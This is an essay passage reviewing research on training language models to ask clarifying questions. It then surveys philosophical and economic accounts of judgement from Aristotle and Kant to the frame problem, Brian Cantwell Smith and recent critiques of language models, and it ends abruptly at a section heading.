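Ratings of single replies, from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons, helped little or not at all. Rating by the final answer improved all three models. The models that could choose whether to ask a question improved less but also asked fewer questions.

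CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. In simulated tests, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 16.5 per cent of hard maths problems, while the original model solved 12.5 per cent when instructed to ask questions.

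### Estimating what a question is worth

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the user's meaning is before asking a question. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that a model may be unsure because the request is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer, and that asking the user helps only when the request is ambiguous. A request with several possible readings can also have an obvious one, as when someone says "She's from Boston", which rarely means Boston, Georgia.

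Intent-Sim simulates several exchanges with a user and uses entropy to measure how much the user's apparent intentions vary. The assistant then asks about the requests with the highest entropy, up to a fixed limit. Intent-Sim was better than the other methods at identifying requests that would benefit from clarification in four of six combinations of model and task. However, the models were old, and a system that had been given the possible interpretations generated the questions and answers.

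Uncertainty about what a user wants doesn't by itself make a question useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between two flights on the same airline, where asking about arrival times can help but asking about airlines cannot. In the paper's tests on a newer model, Intent-Sim raised the score on an airline service task from 23.8 to 33.3 per cent but hardly helped with travel planning, where the score rose from 26.7 to 27.6 per cent. A method based on the value of information scored 49.2 per cent there.

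CLEAT measures that value directly. It runs the model several times from the same point in a conversation. In some runs the model asks a particular question, and in others it carries on in its own way. If it succeeds in all four runs after asking about the arrival time, but in only two of four when it carries on, the question's estimated value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A small controller learns to predict these values and asks only when it predicts a gain. The main model trains on the same runs, so it also learns to use the answers. CLEAT beat the strongest rival method by 13.2 percentage points on travel planning and had the best average score in all ten tests.

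### Needless questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, try to limit needless questions with separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. A further reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the right answer. If a table lists losses for 2018 and 2019, for example, asking which year the user means earns more than a vague request for details.

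Three studies allow a comparison of wanted and unwanted questions. The tests differ, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Method | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the final answer (Llama 2) | about 58% | about 53% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8%, up from 16.3% | 27.7%, up from 9.6% |
| CIGAsk | 87.3%, up from 0% | 26.0%, up from 0% |

The figures in the top row are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of questions the model answered directly. They show that this model barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, despite the rule that favoured direct answers in a tie. CollabLLM became more willing to ask for clarification, and it did get better at telling the two kinds of question apart, with d′ rising from 0.32 to 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. But it now asked needlessly about more than a quarter of clear questions,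 possibly because the reward included a bonus for engaging conversation.

CIGAsk was best at separating ambiguous requests from clear ones, but it still asked questions about 26.0 per cent of the clear ones, which would be a nuisance in ordinary use. Only about 16 per cent of the requests in its main collection are ambiguous, so in every 1,000 requests the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

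*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) found mixed results when it compared ways of training a model to work out which of several candidates a user means. One trained model asked questions but was no more accurate than a system that never asked (78.2 per cent, against 79.2). Another, BACE, learned to ask as long as more than one candidate remained, and followed this rule in over 99 per cent of its decisions. Such a rule is easier to learn when the possibilities form a short list than when a user asks an open-ended question, such as how to change a house.

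Instructing a model takes fewer resources than training it, but the effects vary. A prompt describing when to abstain helped the models in *AbstentionBench* without making them much more likely to abstain needlessly, and the instruction to check requirements first also helped on SaliTrap. But when Li, Wu and Meng told a small Qwen model that it could either ask or answer, it asked questions in response to 41.0 per cent of clear requests and only 32.9 per cent of ambiguous ones.

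### Simulated users and real ones

Much of this training relies on simulated users who know exactly what they want and can say so. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the simulated user could see the expected answer. Asking questions raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even when the original question was unambiguous. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but other replies may still have contained hints. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the same model plays the user and marks the answers, so the trained assistant could learn to suit that particular model.

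Real people give models less helpful information. If a model asks a user whether their father can manage stairs, the user may not know, or may give an optimistic answer. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a trial with 1,298 members of the public, in which language models identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of prepared scenarios. When people described the scenarios themselves, the rate was below 34.5 per cent, no better than in a group without AI.

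Among the training methods described here, CollabLLM has the best evidence from real users. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time than with the original model. People took longest with the version that was instructed, but not trained, to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM also sometimes asked for information people had already given. People writing a personal statement may welcome more discussion than people who want a quick answer, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

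### Training for priority

These remedies mostly concern whether and what to ask, and much less how to weight the points in a reply. *Asking What Matters* (2026) comes closest to training a sense of priority. The researchers removed details from software bug reports and trained a model to ask for them. After learning from examples, the model often asked generic questions or asked about details already in the report. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward more useful questions. This teaches a model which missing details matter, but not which of its own recommendations should come first.

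CollabLLM's penalty for long conversations discourages padding, and on the maths problems it helped cut the average conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. But a short reply can still put the wrong point first. Scoring replies by what happens next could be adapted to address this. In the café example, a simulated owner would read the comments, act on whichever fault seemed most serious, and see how the business fared. The reply that was mostly about the sales forecast would then score badly.

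## Judgement as distinct from knowledge and rules

A developer could reward an assistant for discussing a café's lease before its logo, and the assistant might learn to do so every time. Whether it would then have learned judgement or only another rule depends on what judgement is. In the working sense, judgement begins where stated rules no longer settle a case, but this doesn't explain what settles it instead. Philosophers, AI researchers and economists have given different answers, and some of them use the word "judgement" for different abilities.

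### Aristotle on particulars

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, separates practical wisdom from scientific knowledge. Scientific knowledge concerns things that cannot be otherwise, such as the sum of a triangle's angles, and a teacher can pass it on by proof. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about human goods that action can bring about. Nobody can prove what to do in the same way, because circumstances vary. (In the standard English translation by W. D. Ross, "judgement" has a narrower meaning, the ability to tell what is fair in a case. Practical wisdom is closer to the working sense.)

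A general statement can be true but useless. In Aristotle's example, someone who asks which medicines to take learns nothing from being told to take whatever a doctor would prescribe. Similarly, a man who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make people healthy than one who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle concludes that people with experience often act better than people with theory, and that anyone who can have only one kind of knowledge should prefer knowledge of particulars.

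However, "chicken is wholesome" is still a general truth that a cook could read in a book. Aristotle's example of water adds a fact about a particular case. A person may not know that all water that weighs heavy is bad, or may not know that this particular water weighs heavy. The second fact wouldn't be in a book, but the person could learn it by weighing the water, so the mistake might still be plain ignorance of a fact. Aristotle comes closest to describing judgement as a separate ability when he compares grasping the particular to the kind of perception that lets us see that the figure in front of us is a triangle.

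This perception takes time to develop. Aristotle observes that young people become good mathematicians, but "a young man of practical wisdom cannot be found". He explains that mathematics works by abstraction, while practical wisdom depends on particulars, which become familiar only through experience. He advises listening to older people even when they can't prove what they say, because "experience has given them an eye".

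Some people choose badly despite long experience, and Aristotle explains this by character. He defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen, so a swindler who reads every victim perfectly is clever. Practical wisdom also requires the right goal, and wickedness distorts a person's view of which goals are worth pursuing, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a related demand in his recent account of judgement. Deliberate mistakes show the difference between skill and practical wisdom. A piano teacher who plays a wrong note on purpose is more skilled than one who does it by accident, but a guardian who knowingly wastes a child's inheritance is worse than one who wastes it by mistake.

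### Kant's regress

Kant, in *The Analytic of Principles*, a division of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), describes understanding as the faculty of rules and judgement as the faculty of telling whether something falls under a rule. He argues that rules cannot take over this second job. Suppose that a block of flats has the rule "Keep the staircase clear", and a resident has left a folded pushchair on the landing. The argument then runs as follows:

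1. A rule can guide people only if they can tell whether the case in front of them falls under it. Here, they have to tell whether the pushchair is an obstruction.
2. Suppose that they can tell this only by means of another rule, such as "Anything that would slow people down in a fire is an obstruction".
3. The fire rule is also a rule, so people have to tell whether the pushchair falls under that one too.
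4. By the same supposition, they need a further rule for applying the fire rule, another for applying that, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can consult an endless series of rules, yet people do apply rules.
6. The supposition is therefore false, and people must sometimes apply a rule without another rule to tell them how.

Allison (2001) writes in *Kant's Theory of Taste* that, at some level, a person must simply be able to see whether a case falls under a rule.

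The argument is sound, but it doesn't show what does the seeing. The landlord might install a light beam that sets off an alarm when anything narrows the landing to less than a metre. The alarm would end the series without using a further rule. A mechanism, a habit or a trained eye could each meet the argument's requirement.

Kant goes further and calls judgement "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". The regress supports part of this, since a pupil taught only rules would be unable to use them. It does not support Kant's other belief, that some people naturally lack judgement and no school can supply it. In a footnote, he equates this lack with stupidity and says it has no remedy.

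Kant gives the example of a physician, judge or ruler who knows many excellent rules, perhaps well enough to teach them, but still makes mistakes in applying them. He gives two possible causes, of which only the second can be remedied. The physician may understand the rule in the abstract but lack the talent for telling whether a concrete case comes under it, or may have had too little training through examples and practice.

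Kant thinks examples also have a drawback. They rarely fit a rule exactly, and people who rely on them get used to treating rules as formulas instead of principles. He calls examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the wheeled frame that holds up a child learning to walk, and says that people who lack the talent for judgment will always need them.

Kant makes an exception for a few basic concepts, such as "cause". He thinks philosophy can specify in advance that "cause" corresponds in experience to one thing regularly following another in time. He gives no such specification for concepts like "obstruction" or "pneumonia".

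### Finding a concept for the case

In the first *Critique*, the person judging already has the rule. Kant's later *Critique of Judgment* (1790) adds cases where the person doesn't. Judgement is "determining" when a person has the general rule or concept and places the particular case under it, as when a doctor checks whether a rash is measles. It is "reflecting" when the person has only the particular case and must find something general that fits it, as when a doctor sees six workers from one factory with a cough that matches no known disease and works out what they have in common.

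Scholars disagree about how separate determining and reflecting judgement are. Allison discusses Béatrice Longuenesse's view that they are complementary sides of judgement, and that what is new in Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgement* is judgements that are *merely* reflecting. He finds one passage she cites as confirmation less than decisive, but agrees that every ordinary judgement about experience involves both. In *Subsuming ‘determining’ under ‘reflecting’*, Dunn (2021) objects to the mainstream habit of treating a settled concept as the goal of all judging, because it neglects the independence of the power of judgement.

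The example of the doctor checking for measles shows why the two are hard to separate. Before checking, the doctor had to think of measles, out of hundreds of diseases that might have come to mind. The regress argument begins after the doctor has thought of it.

### The frame problem

AI researchers encountered the difficulty of bringing the right thing to mind when they tried to program common sense. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote everyday knowledge in formal logic so that a program could prove a plan would work. One plan was to look up a person's number in the telephone book, dial it and have a conversation. Their premises were not enough to prove the plan would work, because nothing in them guaranteed that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the book, or that the other person is still at home.

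McCarthy and Hayes added the missing statements, but every action needs its own. With *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, a program might need *m* × *n* statements, so 50 actions and 200 facts could require 10,000. This is the narrow version of the frame problem. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls it the technical or logical version, to distinguish it from the philosophical one.

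*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) explains why obvious shortcuts fail. The rule "blue things stay blue" would replace many separate statements, but it fails when someone paints a blue thing red. A program could instead assume that an action changes only what its definition lists. But it would then infer that a turkey is still in the kitchen after someone carries it to the table on a plate, if the definition of carrying the plate doesn't mention the turkey.

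The wider version concerns relevance, and Dennett introduces it with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. R1 knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next model, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

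R2D1 has to examine each fact before ignoring it, so ignoring a fact takes as much work as considering it. More rules about relevance would not help a system that works by deduction. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that new axioms in such a system can only add conclusions. The system would still produce every useless conclusion, along with a statement that it was useless. Dennett thinks the robot needs to work with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, without going through the rest to choose it. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) defines the wider problem as explaining, without magic, how a system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context.

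Better knowledge would not solve this. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It assigns a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 still could not tell from these probabilities that the effect on the bomb is the one that matters.

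One proposed remedy was to store stereotypes of familiar situations, each specifying what to notice. A program with a stereotype of a restaurant would attend to the menu and ignore the ceiling. Dennett accepts that people use such shortcuts, but people also have a deeper understanding to fall back on when something unusual happens. These programs lacked that understanding and behaved like insects repeating a fixed routine. He also concedes that intelligent people overlook obvious flaws in their plans, so a solution would not have to be perfect.

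The frame problem resembles Kant's regress, since in both a rule meant to save work creates more of it. But more time could help R2D1, which could finish a finite list if it had a week before the bomb went off. It would not help the resident with the pushchair, who has only one object and one rule to consider and would still need to see that the rule applies.

### Working out what outcomes are worth

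Economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the word a different job. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), they start from the usual theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a person picks the action *x* with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff of *x* = sum over possible states of P(state | evidence) × u(*x*, state)

Prediction supplies the probabilities, P. Decision problems usually state the payoffs, u, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone has to work them out, which takes time and effort. They call working out the payoffs judgement.

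One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a £200 payment has a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Approving a fraud loses £200, approving a genuine payment earns £4, and refusing a fraud costs nothing. Approving is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 200 = −£36.80. If turning away a genuine customer costs £20 in lost goodwill, refusing is worth 0.8 × −20 = −£16, and the bank should refuse. If it costs £100, refusing is worth −£80, and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision changes with the value placed on lost goodwill. Choosing the scores of 10, −2 and −50 in the earlier example of the manager who asked an assistant to "finalise" a report would likewise count as judgement.

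The same paper describes a scan that shows a 66.6 per cent chance that a mass in the liver is benign, a 33.3 per cent chance that it is malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance that it isn't real. These numbers aren't enough to decide whether to take a biopsy. Someone also has to work out how good or bad it would be in each case to take a biopsy or to do nothing.

Agrawal and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that judgement takes human understanding and "is not a prediction problem". They assume this because no AI of the time could infer what people value, beyond simple experiments in closed settings. They also hold that once somebody knows the best action in each state, a programmer can encode it, as with self-driving cars. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they say that people exercise judgement when nobody can describe the objective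 in code. On this view, a decision can stop needing judgement once people have studied it enough.

This division is almost the opposite of Kant's. Kant would call telling whether a payment is a case of fraud judgement, but the economists count it as prediction. They are closer to Aristotle, especially in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, where a decision maker can learn the payoffs only by experiencing a state. However, their model does not include Aristotle's requirement that the person's aims be good.

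### Four doctors and one prescription

A woman of 74 comes to a clinic wheezing and short of breath at night. The nurse's note records swollen ankles and says that the woman sleeps propped up on three pillows. The doctor knows the guidelines for asthma and for heart failure by heart, follows the one for asthma and prescribes steroid tablets. In fact she has heart failure, which can also cause wheezing, and steroids can make it worse by causing the body to retain fluid. The doctor could have made this mistake in several ways:

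| Doctor | How the prescription came about |
|---|---|
| Dr Ahmed | Considered heart failure, but looked at the ankles and decided that they weren't swollen enough to count |
| Dr Bell | Read the nurse's note, but never thought of heart failure |
| Dr Costa | Thought heart failure the likelier cause, but treated the risk from steroids as trivial |
| Dr Dean | Recognised heart failure, but didn't want to stay late arranging a referral |

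Dr Ahmed is Kant's learned physician. A further rule might help, such as "Ankles count as swollen if a thumb leaves a dent", but Dr Ahmed would still have to tell whether a faint mark was a dent. Practice on many ankles would help if the mistake came from lack of training. For Aristotle, the mistake is about the particular, like the mistake about the water. The economists would say that Dr Ahmed predicted badly but would find no fault with the doctor's judgement.

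Dr Bell could have applied the right guideline, and a colleague who asked "Could this be heart failure?" might have corrected the mistake. Dr Ahmed had already considered that question and answered it wrongly. So prompting someone with the question can distinguish a failure to consider it, as in the frame problem, from a failure to answer it correctly, as in Kant's example. The economists' formula doesn't capture Dr Bell's mistake well because it sums over possible states and assumes that the decision maker has already listed them.

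Only Dr Costa lacks judgement in the economists' sense. Kant's account can also cover this case if we say that Dr Costa misapplied the rule against treatments that do more harm than good. But almost any bad decision can be described as a misapplied rule, so the account does little to distinguish one failure from another.

Dr Dean saw the case correctly, thought of the right guideline and may have known exactly what the steroids would do. Aristotle would call this cleverness used for a bad end. Whether economists would call it a good decision depends on whose payoffs they count, since the prescription gave Dr Dean a better evening but was bad for the patient.

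Strictly, Aristotle would place diagnosis outside practical wisdom, because health is the aim of medicine, which he considers an art, while practical wisdom concerns living well as a whole. He uses medical examples as comparisons. A closer example of practical wisdom would be deciding whether the woman should accept a treatment that might add a year to her life but would keep her in hospital for most of that year.

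### What would count as evidence

To test for judgement in the economists' sense, an examiner would hold the probabilities fixed and change what is at stake. A doctor with judgement who is told that a patient has a 10 per cent chance of heart failure might order a blood test but not a risky operation. The examiner would need an independent view of what the outcomes are worth to the patient, and would learn little from decisions where the payoffs were already specified.

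Dennett suggests a test for sensitivity to relevance when he describes making himself a midnight snack. We credit him with intelligence because he would have acted differently if someone had told him the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty. A good test would also include changes that make no difference, such as a plate of another colour, and would set a time limit. Li and colleagues wrote paired questions much like this, but without the time limit, in which the user has to move either a heavy couch or a light lamp.

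Kant would not accept reciting a guideline, or even teaching it, as evidence of judgement. His physician would have to sort new cases correctly, including borderline ones that differ from the textbook examples, because otherwise the physician might still be relying on those examples. Evidence of reflecting judgement would be harder to collect, because the examiner would need cases that no existing concept fits, and would have to see whether the physician's new concept also suited later patients.

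Aristotle's standard is the most demanding. A right action is not enough for him, because a person can reach it through a false premise. The chatbot that recommended driving to the car wash because walking burns calories did this. Aristotle also requires that the person choose the action for its own sake and from a settled character. An examiner could test in an afternoon whether Dr Ahmed notices swollen ankles, but would have to watch Dr Dean on many busy evenings to judge character.

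## Whether a system trained to predict text can judge

Aristotle's standard covers what a person cares about as well as what the person does, and it is hard to see how a language model could meet it. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith sets a similar standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the best-known modern argument that AI cannot judge. Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence in *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a lecture from the same year. Reckoning is the calculating ability at which computers excel, while judgement is careful, impartial thought that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

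Reckoning includes much more than arithmetic. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) credits it with gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation. But on Smith's view, a system that only reckons has no grasp that its symbols are about something.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Lucy Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer that has to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to that one. It can't distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot. A person might miss the swap too, but if they learned of it, they would understand that the file had gone to the wrong stick and would want the file back.

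Smith's argument has five steps:

1. A judge must distinguish the world from its own picture of the world, and let the world correct the picture when the two differ.
2. The difference between right and wrong must also matter to the judge.
3. A judge must take itself to be a knower, something that can get the world right or wrong.
4. Present AI systems represent the world in ways that matter to people, but nothing matters to the systems.
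5. Present AI systems therefore do not judge, however well they reckon.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The conclusion applies only to existing methods and those Smith could foresee. He expected that people would one day live alongside intelligent synthetic creatures.

The hardest premise to test is that nothing matters to the systems, or, as Smith wrote, that they "don't give a damn". Most people would accept this about a pocket calculator, but Smith gave no test that a more complicated machine could pass or fail. Keer found it hard to tell when Smith was describing a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory.

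Mitchell applies the argument to chatbots, which became popular after Smith's book came out. Smith held that dividing the world into objects takes intelligence. For example, there may be no definite answer to whether a rock in the sea counts as an island, and people settle on one that suits their purposes. Mitchell points out that language models receive these divisions "on a silver platter", in text that people have written. She also thinks that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

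She adds that AI still can't deal reliably with anything outside its training. This claim can be tested, and it looks weaker now that a model has solved open problems in black-hole physics. Her claim about the missing self doesn't depend on test results. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that the AI and consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere similarly said at a memorial event that language models bear out Smith's critique and have not made it obsolete.

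### A verdict as a prediction

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the way models produce text. They compare repeated next-token prediction to a random walk, in which each token is a place and the probabilities determine where the walker goes next. They argue that this procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones. In their account, a model's conclusion is only the place where the walk stops, and its judgement is "merely a linguistic prediction".

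They then compare people with models at seven stages of forming a judgement:

| Stage | People | Language models, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from what they perceive and from other people | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make out objects, intentions and threats | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Remember events and have a feel for how objects and minds behave | Store associations between words |
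| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Ask what causes what, and what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice their own doubts and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Commit themselves and live with the consequences | Predict words with nothing at stake |

The entries on motivation and value restate Smith's premise that nothing matters to the systems. The others concern abilities, and some go further than the evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack metacognition entirely, and that "I'm not sure" is only more text when a model writes it. But probes have found signs inside models that a question is unanswerable, at least for single questions. A model that has to produce an output also doesn't have to give a verdict, since it can write "I can't tell from this".

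Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think better models will solve the problem. In their view, training on human ratings teaches a model to act as if it had preferences without giving it any, and larger models produce more probable text without checking it against the world. They call it "epistemia" when plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that users get an answer without having judged anything. They say epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate.

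However, a patient who takes a good doctor's word has also done no judging. This differs from taking a model's word only if the doctor has evaluated the evidence and the model has not, so the complaint about users depends on the claim about models.

### Rating the news

The phrase "simulation of judgment" comes from a paper by an overlapping team, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). The team gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose assessors consider factors such as editorial standards, corrections and ownership.

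The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 per cent of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. The researchers also used ratings from another service, Media Bias/Fact Check, for 916 of the sites. Agreement was often above 90 per cent for sites with high or low credibility. The models differed on those in the middle. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of them unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more evenly divided.

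Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, and that models extend the association to legitimate right-leaning journalism. They do not take the difference as a sign of partisan preference.

Each model also generated keywords for its verdicts. Those for reliable sites included terms for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, while those for unreliable sites included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". When the models picked decisive words from the homepage, "local news" tended to appear for reliable sites, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. Keywords that only summarised the content were similar for both groups, which suggests that presentation mattered more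 than topic.

These keywords are weak evidence of how the models decided. A model gave its keywords in the same reply as its verdict, and once it had called a site unreliable, "misinformation" was a natural word to add, whatever the verdict was based on. Models were also poor at reporting their own priorities when they summarised documents.

A test without the homepages gives better evidence. Given only a site's web address, Gemini had an F1 score of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the homepage and 0.79 with it. The models therefore seem to have relied heavily on what they had already learned about the outlets. But a media analyst could also rate many outlets from their names alone, and a homepage may give little information about corrections or owners.

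Loru and colleagues then gave the same task to 50 Italian volunteers without expert training and to a group of agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The volunteers and the agents chose and ranked five of six criteria, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covers 27 Italian-language sites.

The agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. A system that rejected every site would also identify all the unreliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked clear ownership information highly, as professional fact-checkers might, while the volunteers gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

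Loru and colleagues think that the volunteers probably put accuracy first because they reasoned about content, and that the models did so because of word associations. The rankings can't confirm this, since both groups put accuracy first. The evidence from keywords and web addresses is only about the models, and the volunteers might also have been repeating something they had learned to say. The results do show that agreement with experts is a poor test of whether someone is judging, because the volunteers were surely judging and they agreed with the experts less than the agents did.

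The use of different cues also doesn't show that judgement is absent. An editor with thirty years' experience may recognise a bad newspaper by its tone, and Aristotle would say that experience had given her an eye for it. The important cases are those where the cue misleads, as when a careful right-leaning paper shares some vocabulary with careless ones. The models did worse on such papers, which is the study's best evidence of a fault. But a reader who distrusts every right-leaning paper is still making a judgement, even if it is a bad one. A stronger test would change a homepage's political vocabulary while keeping its corrections policy and named authors, and then do the reverse.

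Loru and colleagues also contrast NewsGuard's explicit standards with the models' implicit habits. Kant's regress makes this a poor reason to deny that models judge, because NewsGuard's assessors can't have a further rule for applying every standard. If judgement is not rule-following, a trained network could judge without explicit rules, but lacking them isn't evidence that it does, since the light beam on the landing has no explicit rules either and doesn't judge.

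### What "only prediction" leaves open

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferences such as "it predicts tokens, so it cannot judge". A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of cells that fire. A simpler description of a system rules out an ability only if there is evidence that a system of that kind could not have it.

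The fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't show whether it can judge, because a network could work out the probabilities in different ways. Suppose a medical note describes a woman with swollen ankles who sleeps on three pillows, and ends with "The most likely diagnosis is". In predicting the next token, a network might make "heart failure" probable by copying a nearly identical note from its training text, or by combining the signs in a way that also works for patients unlike any in that text.

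Millière and Buckner don't take good answers as proof that a language model is judging. They discuss a machine, now called Blockhead, that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Its designers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it. It behaves like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers deny that it is intelligent, because it only looks up answers. A language model was trained on so much text that it may produce some of its replies in a similar way.

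There is evidence that models can do more than look up what they saw in training. In one set of tests, a network learns commands such as "jump twice" and then has to carry out combinations that were not in its training examples. Early networks did badly, but many later transformers, some with adapted designs or training, got most or all of them right. These tests use a small artificial language, so they don't show how a model rates a newspaper.

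Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that they do more than redescribe, because they cite evidence that models lack specific abilities. For example, models did much worse on unseen or hypothetical causal relationships, as one would expect if they relied on associations. This is the right kind of evidence. But if failure on such questions suggests that a model has no grasp of causes, success by a later model should suggest that it has some, and can't be dismissed as surface resemblance.

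The charge of redescription is weaker against Smith's argument, which depends on whether anything matters to the system. The piano comparison gives no reason to think that anything does. We know how hammers and strings produce harmony, but nobody knows what arrangement of calculations, if any, would make a result matter to a machine. Nobody can fully explain how neurons make things matter to people either, but we already know that things matter to them.

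### From wallpaper cleaner to toy

Another reply starts from training. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a thing's function can change when its makers adapt it to a new purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has changed the basic product for that purpose, so on this view its function is still to displace water, as it was designed to do.

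Language models are first trained to predict text, and post-training then adapts them to answering questions and giving advice. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that giving advice has become part of what the models do, and that people may hold them to the standards for advice.

They also argue that "just a next-token predictor" explains too little. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't account for why only one of them can explain how to whisk an egg. That difference depends on the larger patterns each model has learned. Similarly, in biology, looking only at individual genes misses how a whole genome works together. They add that if the simplest description were always the true one, we could go further and say that models only multiply numbers.

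This is a good reply to the claim that models "merely" predict text, but a system can have a function without having the ability that people normally use to perform it. For example, a fortune-telling machine at a fair exists to give advice but doesn't judge anything. The argument also makes a model's function depend on what training improves. If raters reward replies that look complete, as they may, then the model's function may be partly to please raters. Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether models understand what they write.

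### When the word "judge" fits

Grzankowski and colleagues took the AI researcher Murray Shanahan to be a leading supporter of the view they reject. He had written that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replied that he never meant to reduce models to prediction, and regretted phrases that suggested it. He was asking when a word like "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it applies first to creatures that find things out and change what they do.

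His example is a pot that may or may not contain water. A person can walk over, look in and report back. A plain chatbot can't, so "believes" doesn't fit it without qualification, even if it talks as well as a person. Shanahan describes a series of systems for which the word becomes gradually more suitable:

- a bare model that only turns text into probabilities;
- a chatbot built round that model;
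- a system that also takes in images;
- one that can fetch web pages or run programs;
- one that controls a robot or a character in a virtual world.

He doesn't discuss judgement, but the same approach would suit it. An agent that opens a second flight reservation, sees that the user's request was ambiguous and holds off cancelling is closer to the person with the pot than a chatbot that only discusses flights is. The agent also meets part of Smith's requirement, because it uses a record to correct its first assumption. Smith could answer that the agent still doesn't care which reservation it cancels.

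He also had a reason to distrust arguments based on how people use words. Mitchell quotes him on one of his two great fears about AI, which was that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect nothing more of one another. If that happened, "judge" might seem a natural word for these systems because people had begun to mean less by it. Shanahan's approach partly allows for this, because he ties words to what a system can do in the world and not to how convincing it sounds.

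### People as pattern completers

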